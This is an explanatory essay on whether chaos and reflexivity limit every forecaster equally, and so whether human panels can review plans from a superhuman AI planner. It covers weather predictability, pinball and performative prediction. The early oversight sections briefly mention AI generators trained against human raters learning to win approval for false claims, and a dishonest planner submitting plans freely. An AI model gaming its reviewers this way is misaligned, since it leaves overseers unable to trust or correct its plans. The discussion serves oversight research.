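# Do shared limits on prediction make superhuman plans easier for humans to review?

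## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

AI oversight is the study of how people can direct and check AI systems, including systems that may come to outperform them at the same work. An AI system that plans better than any human expert may propose plans that the people in charge cannot properly assess and can only approve on trust. Limits on prediction may reduce this problem. Nobody can forecast the weather day by day a month ahead, and it is hard to forecast how a market will respond to a policy that its traders have already read about. If such limits apply to an AI system as much as they do to people, its long-range plans cannot depend on foresight that people lack, and people may be better able to judge those plans than the difference in intelligence suggests.

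Suppose a regional authority asks an AI system for a ten-year plan for a river basin. The plan settles how much water three reservoirs release and when, which levees to raise, and what farms pay for irrigation. A panel of hydrologists, economists and local officials must approve the plan or send it back. The AI system is the *planner*, and it counts as superhuman if it plans better than the best humans in the domain. The panel is the *reviewer*, meaning the humans who decide, with or without tools, whether a plan may go ahead. The planner may have processed every gauge record in the basin and simulated a million decades, while the panel has a few weeks to review a long document. The *review gap* is the difference between what the planner can foresee or understand about the plan and what the panel can.

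The panel's judgement matters most in designs that separate planning from action. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed such a design in 2023, called the open agency model. He contrasted it with the older picture of a single agent that plans internally and then acts. In his design, generative models produce many different proposals and separate critics compare them. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under budgets and schedules, while further monitoring guides revision. The plans have to be described outside any one model because other components must act on them, and Drexler treats a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. His follow-up, *Role Architectures*, assigns choice to humans, and evaluation and explanation to AI systems.

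This design does not limit the planner's ability. Drexler stresses that he is dividing roles, and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of them. Much of the safety therefore has to come from selecting the plan. If the river panel cannot tell a sound plan from a plausible one, its vote adds little. AI critics can help, but then the panel must decide which critics to believe. Drexler also concedes that although the components that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, he expects humans to manage this only "with caveats".

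### Checking a solution and checking a plan

The hope that people can review work they could not have produced rests on the observation that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but anyone can check a finished grid. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, where recognising an item differs from recalling it, and to the "P versus NP" problem in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians and programmers already check AI-written work without needing to be as clever as the system that produced it. Mathematicians run proofs through Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and programmers run code against unit tests, as Cunningham (2025) points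 out in *LLM verification*.

Even for finished products, checking is not always easier than generating. *The Future of Facts* cites work in which imperfect checkers make the advantage of checking fragile, and other work in which the ability to generate exceeds the ability to verify. In the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one commenter attributes the difficulty to adversaries, because a checker must then handle any input, including the one an opponent would pick. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good checker: its acceptances track the truth, running it takes far fewer resources than producing a candidate, and a generator trained against it cannot learn to win approval for false claims. According to the paper, such checkers exist only for proofs, program execution, the rules of games and similar formal domains, and human raters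 fail the third condition when a generator is trained against them hard enough. The measurement it cites, by Gao and colleagues in 2023, concerned learned reward models (AI models trained to score outputs), so it is weak evidence about a panel that reads a single river plan. It is more relevant to a planner trained for years on what panels approve.

The ten-year river plan is also hard to review because whether it is good depends partly on a decade of rain, crop prices and elections, while everything needed to check a sudoku grid is on the page. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman make much the same distinction between a bridge design, whose stability engineers can test before anyone builds it, and a company's strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until the company has tried it.

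The panel can't wait to see how the plan turns out, because it must vote before the decade begins. Even the outcome wouldn't settle whether the plan was good, since a reckless plan might happen to face mild winters and a careful one the worst flood in a century. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as one natural category, and a commenter there separates tasks that are merely expensive to check from the others. The river plan is not merely expensive to check, because no amount of money would let the panel see year ten before it votes.

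According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current formally verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and the number of states to check grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Daily releases from three reservoirs over ten years come to about 11,000 decisions. Even if someone formally checked all of them, the check would show only that the plan obeys certain rules within a model of the basin, not that the basin behaves like the model.

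### The terms

*Chaos* is behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow until they decide the outcome. Weather is the standard example. A slight error in today's temperature readings grows over time, and the time a small forecast error takes to double is the *error-doubling time*. After enough doublings, the forecast is no better than the system's long-run statistics. The lead time beyond which this happens is the *predictability horizon*, which Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put at about ten days for weather simulations. The statistics often still hold beyond the horizon. For example, a hydrologist may know that a flood of a given size comes about once in twenty years without knowing which year it will come.

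*Reflexivity* means that people in a system react to forecasts and plans about it, and so change what happens. If the river plan promises farmers more water in dry years, some of them will plant thirstier crops, which makes the promise harder to keep. If the plan announces a higher levee, people may build houses behind the levee, and the same flood then does more damage. The forecast goes wrong because people reacted to it, however good the original measurements were.

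Either mechanism could produce a *shared limit*, meaning a limit on how well any intelligence can predict the future, whatever its data, models or computing power. A limit that applies only to today's forecasters, using today's instruments, is weaker, and much of the dispute is over which kind of limit a given case shows.

This section also distinguishes three kinds of plan. A *fixed plan* is a sequence of actions settled in advance and carried out regardless of what anyone observes along the way, such as a ten-year calendar of reservoir releases. A *feedback plan* is a rule that chooses each action from what the operators have observed so far, such as cutting deliveries to farms by a tenth if the reservoirs are below a set level at the end of March. A *robust plan* does acceptably well across many possible futures but need not be the best in any one of them. Feedback and robustness often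 go together, but a plan can have either without the other. For example, a levee built high enough for almost any flood is robust without using feedback, while a release rule tuned closely to the past thirty years of rainfall uses feedback but may fail badly if the climate shifts.

### The five premises and the reply to them

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Chaos and reflexivity cap how far ahead anyone can foresee what certain systems will do.
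2. The cap binds the planner and the reviewer alike.
3. Past the cap, the planner's extra intelligence buys it little additional foresight.
4. Good plans for such systems must therefore rely on feedback and robustness, and not on long chains of foreseen consequences.
5. Humans can judge plans of that kind more easily than plans that rest on such chains.

If all five assumptions hold, the review gap in these systems is narrower than we would expect from the planner's general superiority, but the plans could still be too hard for the panel to judge.

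Premise 3 follows almost immediately from the two premises before it if it is read narrowly, as a claim about day-by-day forecasts. If it is read broadly, as a claim about every kind of foresight, it is open to challenge, because a planner might know the basin's long-run statistics far better than the panel does, and many decisions in a ten-year plan depend on events a few days away, well inside the horizon.

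The "must" in premise 4 assumes that the planner cannot engineer the unpredictability away. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* disputes this, arguing that the instability that makes a system hard to predict also makes it powerful to control. Premise 4 also covers only good plans, and a careless or dishonest planner can submit whatever it likes. Even if premise 5 failed, though, premise 4 would give the panel one easy test, which is to reject any plan that works only if a particular storm arrives in a particular week of year six.

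Premise 5 is a claim about human judgement, so no theorem about chaos could establish it. In *Davidmanheim’s Shortform*, David Manheim gives a reason for optimism. He suggests that superhuman designs may stay legible, at least in the near term, where legibility is part of what makes them work, since a city that its residents could not make sense of would be a bad city. One commenter replied with the example of databases that play chess endgames perfectly. Some of their wins take fifty moves, and the commenter argued that any human understanding of those moves is largely an illusion. Such a database is a feedback plan in the strict sense, because it picks each move from the position on the board, so feedback alone does not make a plan intelligible. But the example is weaker evidence against premise 5 than it seems, because exhaustive search of a chess endgame gives complete foresight, which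 nobody managing a river has under premise 1.

The main counterargument accepts that chaos exists and disputes what follows from it. It can be put in the same form:

- (a) The cap lies at different distances in different systems, and human foresight falls well short of it in many of them.
- (b) Better data and models therefore lengthen foresight, a great deal in some places and hardly at all in others.
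- (c) The planner gains more from those models than the reviewer does, because it can use everything they yield and the reviewer only what someone can explain in the time available.
- (d) The review gap therefore stays wide, or grows, even in systems that nobody can forecast far ahead.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* supplies most of (a) and (b). It argues that the dispute depends on whether humanity has already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and it sees no principled reason to think so. It adds that outside control can stabilize some chaotic systems. Rapid vibration, for instance, can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright and steady. The essay also objects that arguments from chaos prove too much, since the same reasoning would show that humans cannot plan either. That objection does not apply to the five premises, which allow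 that people and machines can both plan under chaos and make a claim only about what sort of plan succeeds. The essay does not argue for step (c), which connects the counterargument to review.

The case in favour is also scattered across several writers, none of whom argues all five steps. Heninger and Johnson, who work at the research group AI Impacts, defend the first two premises for chaos and conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems. Barak and Edelman reach a similar view of long-range strategy in business and politics. On premise 4, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) remarks that chaotic games such as pinball reward reacting to new information over planning ahead. A commenter on the forum version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* comes closer to the premise, expecting a capable and well-intentioned system to offer plans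 that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. These texts discuss reflexivity much less than chaos. Premise 5 has the least support, since Manheim's suggestion is tentative and the best examples for the general point about checking versus finding solutions come from sudoku and proofs.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Most of these sources are about something other than review. Barak and Edelman address whether AI systems could take control from humanity, as does *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, and AI Impacts asks how far above human ability an AI system could rise. Their conclusions need some adapting before they apply to the river panel.

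Three questions about a planner are separate: whether it can do harm, whether it outperforms humans, and whether a human can tell its good plans from its bad ones. Its ability to do harm depends largely on what it controls. An AI system that controls the reservoir gates could flood a town using a forecast that any hydrologist could match. A theorem-proving system may far outdo every mathematician and still produce proofs that a small program can check, while an AI system that manages the basin no better than an experienced engineer might write plans that no engineer can follow.

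The five premises concern only whether a human can tell a good plan from a bad one. Even on that question, they address the gap between planner and reviewer, which can close because both are equally unable to predict a plan's results. Barak and Edelman observe that evaluations of human chief executives tend to be controversial. Boards find these judgments hard even though they and the executives have similar minds and the same limits on foresight.

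## Does chaos limit every intelligence equally?

The argument's first two premises are that chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, and that this limit applies equally to the planner and the reviewer. Whether these premises are true depends on how fast small errors grow in a given system and how much of the initial error a better forecaster could remove.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

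Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a system with an initial error e₀, and the error doubles every T days. After t days the error has grown to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable level E. Setting e(t) equal to E and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

horizon = T × log₂(E / e₀)

If E is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, the formula gives the predictability horizon. A dam operator who needs a more exact forecast has to set E lower, which shortens the useful lead time.

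The forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error e₀, so dividing e₀ by ten adds T × log₂(10), or about 3.3 doubling times, whatever its starting value. If errors double once a day, instruments ten times as accurate extend the forecast by about 3.3 days, and instruments a million times as accurate extend it by about 20. Heninger and Johnson describe this as logarithmic returns on reducing the initial uncertainty.

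The formula assumes a perfect model and a constant doubling time. Real doubling times vary with the state of the system, so the atmosphere is easier to forecast in some weeks than in others. Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995), in *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell*, studied doubling times in a simple chaotic model and warned that the average doubling time may not be typical.

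### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger considers three disks near the top of a pinball table, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. He ignores friction and the slope of the table. The player wants the ball to keep bouncing between the disks.

If two balls travel towards a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, the disk's curvature makes them strike it at angles that differ by at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius. Reflection doubles this difference. After crossing the gap L to the next disk, the balls are at least 2L/R × d apart. With Heninger's dimensions, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

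An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in 12 bounces. It is then 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk dead centre while the other missed it. A tenfold gain in accuracy adds about 1.4 predictable bounces here. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre makes about three bounces predictable, and making it a million times more accurate adds fewer than nine.

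Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces, however good its simulation or its launcher. He acknowledges that a superintelligence might do better than people at the eighth bounce by designing better cameras.

The figure of 12 bounces is less certain than the reasoning behind it. Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the rule in quantum mechanics that the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less certain its velocity becomes, and he takes an atom's width as the smallest possible error. But the principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation puts the quantum limit near 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, more than ten million times smaller than an atom. The prediction horizon would then be about 22 bounces. The thermal motion of atoms in the ball and the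 disks would probably prevent anyone from reaching that precision, but even reaching it would add only about ten bounces.

A quantum description of the ball does not help either. Heninger argues in an appendix that the ball's wave function, which gives the odds of finding it in each place, spreads as fast as the ordinary error does. After about a dozen bounces the wave function covers the whole table, so even a perfect calculation would give only odds, not a definite path.

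Players can still become very good at pinball, because the cap on prediction applies only to the chaotic part of the table, around the disks. Heninger observes that professional players keep the ball away from the disks by catching it on the flippers and aiming it up ramps that return it to them.

### When better measurement stops helping

In pinball, a more accurate launch always lets you predict the ball's path further ahead. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist who helped found the study of chaos, described a stricter limit for certain fluids. He proposed that two nearly identical states of such a fluid become as different as two random ones within a finite time, and that making the initial difference smaller cannot lengthen that time.

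A fluid such as the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to continent-wide storm systems, and errors in the smaller motions double faster. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes 5 days to spread from motions 500 km across to motions 1,000 km across, 2.5 days from 250 km to 500 km, 1.25 days from 125 km to 250 km, and so on. A forecaster who measures everything down to 500 km can then predict the 1,000 km motions for 5 days. Measuring down to 250 km extends this to 7.5 days, and measuring down to 125 km extends it to 8.75. Each refinement adds half as much time as the one before, so the total never reaches 10 days, however small the eddies the instruments can measure.

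Lorenz tested the idea with a simplified set of equations for a fluid with about the size and energy of the atmosphere. He found that motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days, and the largest motions for a few weeks.

Lorenz's finite limit on prediction disappears if energy falls off too quickly as motions get smaller. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, reports that turbulence models give an intrinsic limit for three-dimensional turbulence but none for two-dimensional turbulence. Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for an energy distribution that does not suit it. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, this mismatch is the main objection to his model, although meteorologists widely accept the theory itself.

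Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale flow, and not only errors that spread up from the smallest scales, may often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather features. Where this is true, measuring large weather systems better would still improve forecasts, even if Lorenz's limit exists at longer ranges.

### Which limits everyone shares

A forecast can fail for several reasons, and most of them do not limit every intelligence. In the river basin, rain gauges have finite accuracy, and some hillsides have none. The equations for evaporation or snowmelt may be wrong. The computer may treat a whole valley as a single point because it is too slow to simulate the basin in fine detail. Finally, the molecules in the air and water are in random thermal motion, and at smaller scales there is quantum uncertainty.

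A better-equipped forecaster can reduce the errors that come from measurement, the model and limited computing power. For example, a planner might infer more from existing gauges, or find a better equation for snowmelt in records that hydrologists have had for decades. The planner and the panel may well use the same gauges and satellites. Missing data would then limit both of them, but only until someone buys more instruments or interprets the data better.

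Physical noise is the only one of these causes that every forecaster must share, because no amount of data, theory or computing power removes it. But it limits prediction only when a chaotic system amplifies it to a scale people care about. A pendulum clock keeps time even though its molecules jostle, because nothing in it amplifies the jostling. Whether a particular system amplifies noise has to be settled by evidence. Heninger and Johnson leave the question open even for the human brain, where chaotic neurons might pass on atomic-scale noise or might be embedded in larger, non-chaotic structures that damp it out.

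If chaos amplifies physical noise in a system, every forecaster faces the same limit on prediction, but some may be much closer to it than others. The argument that shared limits make superhuman plans easier to review holds only if people are already fairly close to that limit, or at least as close as the planner can get. Claims about limits in social systems, where people react to forecasts, need separate evidence.

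### What stays predictable

A forecaster can still know a lot about averages and odds beyond the horizon. The pinball player cannot say where the ball will be after 20 bounces but can estimate how often it leaves through each gap between the disks. Lorenz (1975) treats the climate as the collection of all the states that the atmosphere passes through over a long but finite period. Predicting the climate then means predicting how the statistics of those states will change, and the limit on forecasting day-by-day weather does not determine how far ahead we can do this.

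Forecasters estimate odds over shorter periods with *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that start from slightly different states. If 30 of 50 runs predict heavy rain in the basin, the forecaster puts the chance near 60 per cent, after correcting for known faults in the model. *Predictability and Chaos*, an encyclopedia entry from 2003, says that accurate odds would probably require a perfect model, but that imperfect ensembles already gave economically useful information well into the second week of a forecast.

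Heninger and Johnson distinguish two cases in which the statistics of a chaotic system can also become unpredictable. In *non-stationary* chaos the statistics drift unpredictably, and in *multistable* chaos the system can settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts. They also think a superintelligence could predict the statistics of chaotic systems better than people can and might find patterns people have missed. If they are right, the third premise is doubtful when read broadly to cover statistics as well as day-by-day forecasts.

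### How firm is the two-week limit on weather?

Weather is the best test of these ideas because forecasters have compared predictions with outcomes daily for decades. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) puts the range of useful day-by-day forecasts at about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades earlier. This improvement fits Lorenz's judgment in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982) that ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time appeared possible.

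To find out how much weather forecasts could still improve, Zhang and colleagues ran the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) from six start dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made ten 20-day forecasts whose starting states differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, then ten more with differences a tenth as large. All the runs used the same model, so the spread between them showed how fast errors would grow even with a perfect model.

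With today's errors, the runs took 10 to 12 days to become as different from one another as randomly chosen weather. With errors a tenth as large, they took 14 to 15 days. One of the more accurate runs was still badly wrong by day 15, predicting slightly mild weather over northern Europe, which had a severe cold spell, and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures stayed near normal or a little above.

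The smaller errors took three to four days to grow to the size of today's, roughly what the horizon formula gives for a doubling time of one day. But the gains from reducing errors shrink faster than the formula predicts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving today's errors would add about two days to the forecast horizon. If each further halving also added two days, a tenfold reduction would add more than six, but their forecasts gained only three to five.

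They describe this with an equation for the error ε, scaled so that ε = 1 when the forecast is no better than random:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here α is the rate at which errors grow in large weather systems, and the factor (1 − ε) stops the growth once the error is as large as it can get. The term β represents error that small, fast motions such as rising moist air keep feeding into the larger flow. If β is zero, a forecast with no initial error stays perfect, and a very small error grows exponentially, as in the horizon formula. If β is positive, the error grows even from a perfect start. Solving the equation from ε = 0 gives the time until the error reaches any level ε:

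t = ln[(αε + β) / (β(1 − ε))] / (α + β)

This time is finite for any tolerable error below 1, which is a simple form of Lorenz's limit. When Zhang and colleagues put an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ into the fitted equation, they got almost the same result as with a tenth of today's error. They concluded that, if the equation holds, even better measurements might add only hours or minutes.

The limit is much shorter for small weather systems. In the experiments, it was below 3 days for features less than 200 km across, below 5 days for those under 400 km, and below 10 days for those under 1,000 km. A river authority might therefore learn a week ahead that a large storm is coming, but not which tributary will get the most rain.

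These experiments measure how fast errors grow in a model, so their results apply to the real atmosphere only if errors grow there in much the same way. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods. In *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, Sun and colleagues (2020) answered that concerns about model error do not apply to the intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a nearly perfect model. This is correct as a point about definitions, but it does not show that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues provided better evidence with a second experiment, in which errors grew similarly in a different American model with a 3 km grid, though they could run only one pair of ten-day simulations with it. They also expect errors to grow faster in models that include more small-scale motion, so two weeks may be slightly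 optimistic.

### A month of foresight, in hindsight

The most direct challenge to the two-week limit comes from machine learning. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on decades of past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted the starting state to reduce that error. They repeated these steps many times, first for two days of weather and then for increasingly long periods.

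The adjusted starting states cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the dates, the researchers extended the search to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, and kept some measurable skill up to day 33. Vonich and Hakim conclude that large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month.

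However, Vonich and Hakim found the starting states by using the outcome. Someone making a forecast on 1 March cannot adjust it to fit the weather of 30 March, and they say they have no method for finding such states in real time. The existence of a good starting state is not surprising in itself, because with a perfect model of a chaotic system, the true starting state would give a perfect forecast however far ahead. Prediction is limited because forecasters never have exactly that state, and nearby states soon develop differently.

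GraphCast has the same difficulty. When Vonich and Hakim ran it from pairs of slightly different starting states, the error doubled about once a day after the third day. At that rate, the horizon formula implies that extending a ten-day forecast to 30 days would require initial errors about a million times smaller. Their search ran into a similar problem. Longer periods needed ever finer adjustments, and they had to switch to a more precise number format for the 32-day searches.

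Their stronger argument is that GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent small-scale motion, so if errors in that motion really scrambled the large-scale weather after two weeks, no starting state should let GraphCast follow the real weather for a month. But this argument holds only if the search corrected mistakes in the starting state. The search could instead have found starting states that cancel out GraphCast's own mistakes, in which case the month of skill would be little evidence about the atmosphere.

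Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which accounts for some of the gap, but much of the gain still seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports that suspicion. For 36 start times from 2017, they left the starting state alone and made small changes to GraphCast's internal weights instead. This cut the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for changing only the starting state and 80 per cent for changing both. We therefore can't tell from a good fit to past weather whether the starting state or the model was at fault.

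The researchers then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. With this rule, the reduction in GraphCast's error fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while the reduction in Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The average gap between the models shrank from 64 percentage points to 10. An improvement found in both models is more likely to reflect a genuine correction to the starting state, though the models might share some faults. It is also much smaller than the original result suggested. When the researchers let the changes to GraphCast vary from day to day, the fit improved further, so they asked how much of the improvement was *overfitting*, meaning a match to one stretch of weather that would not carry over to another. They now say they are less certain whether their month-long result is evidence of a longer limit.

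### Why AI models forecast well without the butterfly effect

AI weather models often forecast as well as the best physics-based models, or better, but tiny errors in them do not show the rapid early growth that Lorenz described. Meteorologists call this rapid growth from the smallest scales the *butterfly effect*. If a model can forecast well without it, the effect may matter less in the real atmosphere than the theory implies.

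*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The data used to train AI weather models leave out small and fast motions because they record the atmosphere on a fairly coarse grid, often at intervals of 6 to 24 hours. A model trained on such data can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without learning the small motions themselves, so it avoids the rapid error growth they would cause.

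The researchers tested this on Lorenz 96, a toy model of the atmosphere. Their version has 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale motion. They trained AI models with identical designs on different amounts of the data. A model trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a model trained on only the slow variables at every tenth step. In the second model, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system.

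Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. It consists of four separate networks, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own, the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour network, and small errors began to grow much as they do in a physics-based model. This result is harder to interpret than the one from the toy atmosphere, because the 1-hour network must run 24 times to cover one day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. The researchers also warn that it produces too much small-scale variation, and they do not claim that it shows the true butterfly effect.

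The coarse models can be trained to run in reverse, which suggests that the system they have learned amplifies small errors less than the real atmosphere does. An AI model trained to work backwards from today's weather stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forward model. Running a physics-based simulation backwards fails almost at once, because reversing friction and mixing makes every small error grow rapidly.

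If this explanation is right, the slow growth of errors in an AI model is poor evidence about the atmosphere, which weakens the case that Vonich and Hakim built on GraphCast. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that four newer AI models, which produce ensemble forecasts, also have trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. However, they tested only one start date, and in three of the four models the small-scale errors were already near their maximum at the first step. Only NeuralGCM had much room to show the growth, and it did not show it.

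The work of Hassanzadeh and colleagues also shows how a forecaster can improve without extending a shared limit on prediction. Their coarse models beat the detailed ones by leaving out what they could not usefully predict. A superhuman planner might do the same in other fields and clearly outperform human experts while remaining subject to the same limit. This approach may have a drawback, since the researchers suspect that the missing small scales are part of the reason AI models do poorly on extremes with no precedent, including the floods that a river authority most needs to anticipate.

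The claim that day-by-day weather forecasts have a limit is about as firm as a claim of this kind can be. Theory predicts the limit, and physics-based models of quite different design show it. Where it lies is less certain. Zhang and colleagues put it at about two weeks for ordinary weather in the middle latitudes, while earlier experiments that Vonich and Hakim cite found 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics, and ensembles keep some skill for about 23 days. The month-long AI forecasts would change this assessment if someone produced them before the weather happened, but so far nobody has.

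The choice between these figures makes little difference to a ten-year plan, because even a 30-day horizon covers less than one per cent of the decade. It matters a great deal for decisions about next week's releases from a reservoir, where forecasters may still be able to extend their range by several days and a better planner could do so first. Outside weather, there is much less evidence for the first premise. Few other systems have a daily record of forecasts and outcomes, and for most of them nobody has measured how fast errors double.

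## Does reflexivity limit foresight in the same way?

People who hear a forecast may change what they do, whereas a storm takes the same course whether or not anyone has forecast it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this made correct economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he argued that any forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described. A forecaster might try to allow for the reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. If Morgenstern was right, reflexivity limits foresight for every intelligence, as chaos does.

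### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Herbert Simon (1954) replied that a published forecast can still be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani's paper, *The Predictability of Social Events*, is about prices, and Simon's is about election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which people hear and may act on. If p is the published forecast and R(p) is the outcome once people have reacted to it, the forecast comes true when R(p) = p.

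Suppose 90 per cent of an electorate would vote if they heard no forecast. A forecast of high turnout makes some of them feel that their vote won't matter, so that

turnout = 0.9 − 0.5 × forecast

If the forecaster publishes 0.9, the forecast that would be correct if kept private, turnout is 0.45. Publishing 0.45 would produce a turnout of 0.675. But if the forecaster publishes 0.6, turnout is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the forecast comes true even though everyone has heard it and reacted.

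Such a forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Turnout lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. As the forecast p rises from 0 to 1, the difference R(p) − p must therefore equal zero somewhere, and there the forecast is right. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees the same result.

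Voters come in whole numbers, so turnout is not strictly continuous, but in a large electorate the steps are usually too small to matter. A more serious question is whether people react so smoothly. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon needed to establish a claim about society, and that a mathematical theorem cannot do this.

Even if a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes how far people will believe the forecast. If half the voters in the example ignore forecasts, turnout is 0.9 − 0.25 × forecast, and the forecast that comes true is 0.72. Publishing 0.6 would then give a turnout of 0.75.

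Researchers disagree about how voters react to polls, even though they have studied these reactions closely. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* reports a survey experiment in which voters were more likely to support a party that was gaining in the polls, but there was no sympathy vote for parties that were losing. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, notes that published studies differ on how strong both effects are. These studies concern party choice, not turnout, but a turnout forecaster would face the same difficulty.

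So when reactions are continuous, reflexivity makes forecasting harder but not impossible. The added difficulty comes from limited knowledge of how people react, which better data and models can improve. A planner that has studied how farmers responded to thousands of past water announcements may know R(p) much better than a panel does.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. Palacio-Vera models a society of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who copy what they expect others to do. Drivers choosing a route to avoid traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If nearly everyone is a tracker and believes a public forecast, it can be correct even when the forecaster could not have made a correct private one. If depositors believe the forecast, predicting a bank run can cause one and predicting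 calm can prevent one, so the forecaster is partly choosing the outcome.

### Reactions with a sudden jump

The 1954 result does not cover reactions that jump when the forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose the river authority publishes a forecast each spring of the share of reservoir water that farms will use. If the forecast is 50 per cent or more, the government rations water and farms use 30 per cent. If it is lower, there is no rationing and farms use 70 per cent. No published figure can be right, because a forecast of 70 per cent leads farms to use 30 per cent and a forecast of 30 per cent leads them to use 70 per cent. The smallest error the authority can achieve is 20 percentage points, by publishing 50 per cent.

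Jumps of this kind are common where officials act on thresholds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level. There are other obstacles besides jumps. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

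The river authority could not publish a correct figure however intelligent it was, so this is a shared limit in a sense. But it limits only what anyone can truthfully announce, not what they can foresee. Anyone who knows the rationing rule can predict exactly how much water farms will use after each possible announcement. Chaos limits foresight itself, so keeping a weather forecast secret does not make it more accurate.

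The authority could also toss a coin each spring to decide whether to publish 50 per cent or a figure just below it. Its forecasts would then average about 50 per cent, and so would the farms' water use. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find a randomised forecast that is right on average in this way, however abruptly people react, and can learn it efficiently from observed reactions. But the authority's forecast would still be wrong by about 20 points every year.

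Perdomo also shows that such a forecast can be almost useless. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the published forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower when it is above 50 per cent. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 per cent and a figure slightly above it is right on average. But the forecasts do not help anyone tell which events will happen, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for always forecasting 50 per cent. If the forecaster always publishes zero instead, the event happens only 1 per cent of the time. This makes it easier to predict, so the average squared error falls to 0.01.

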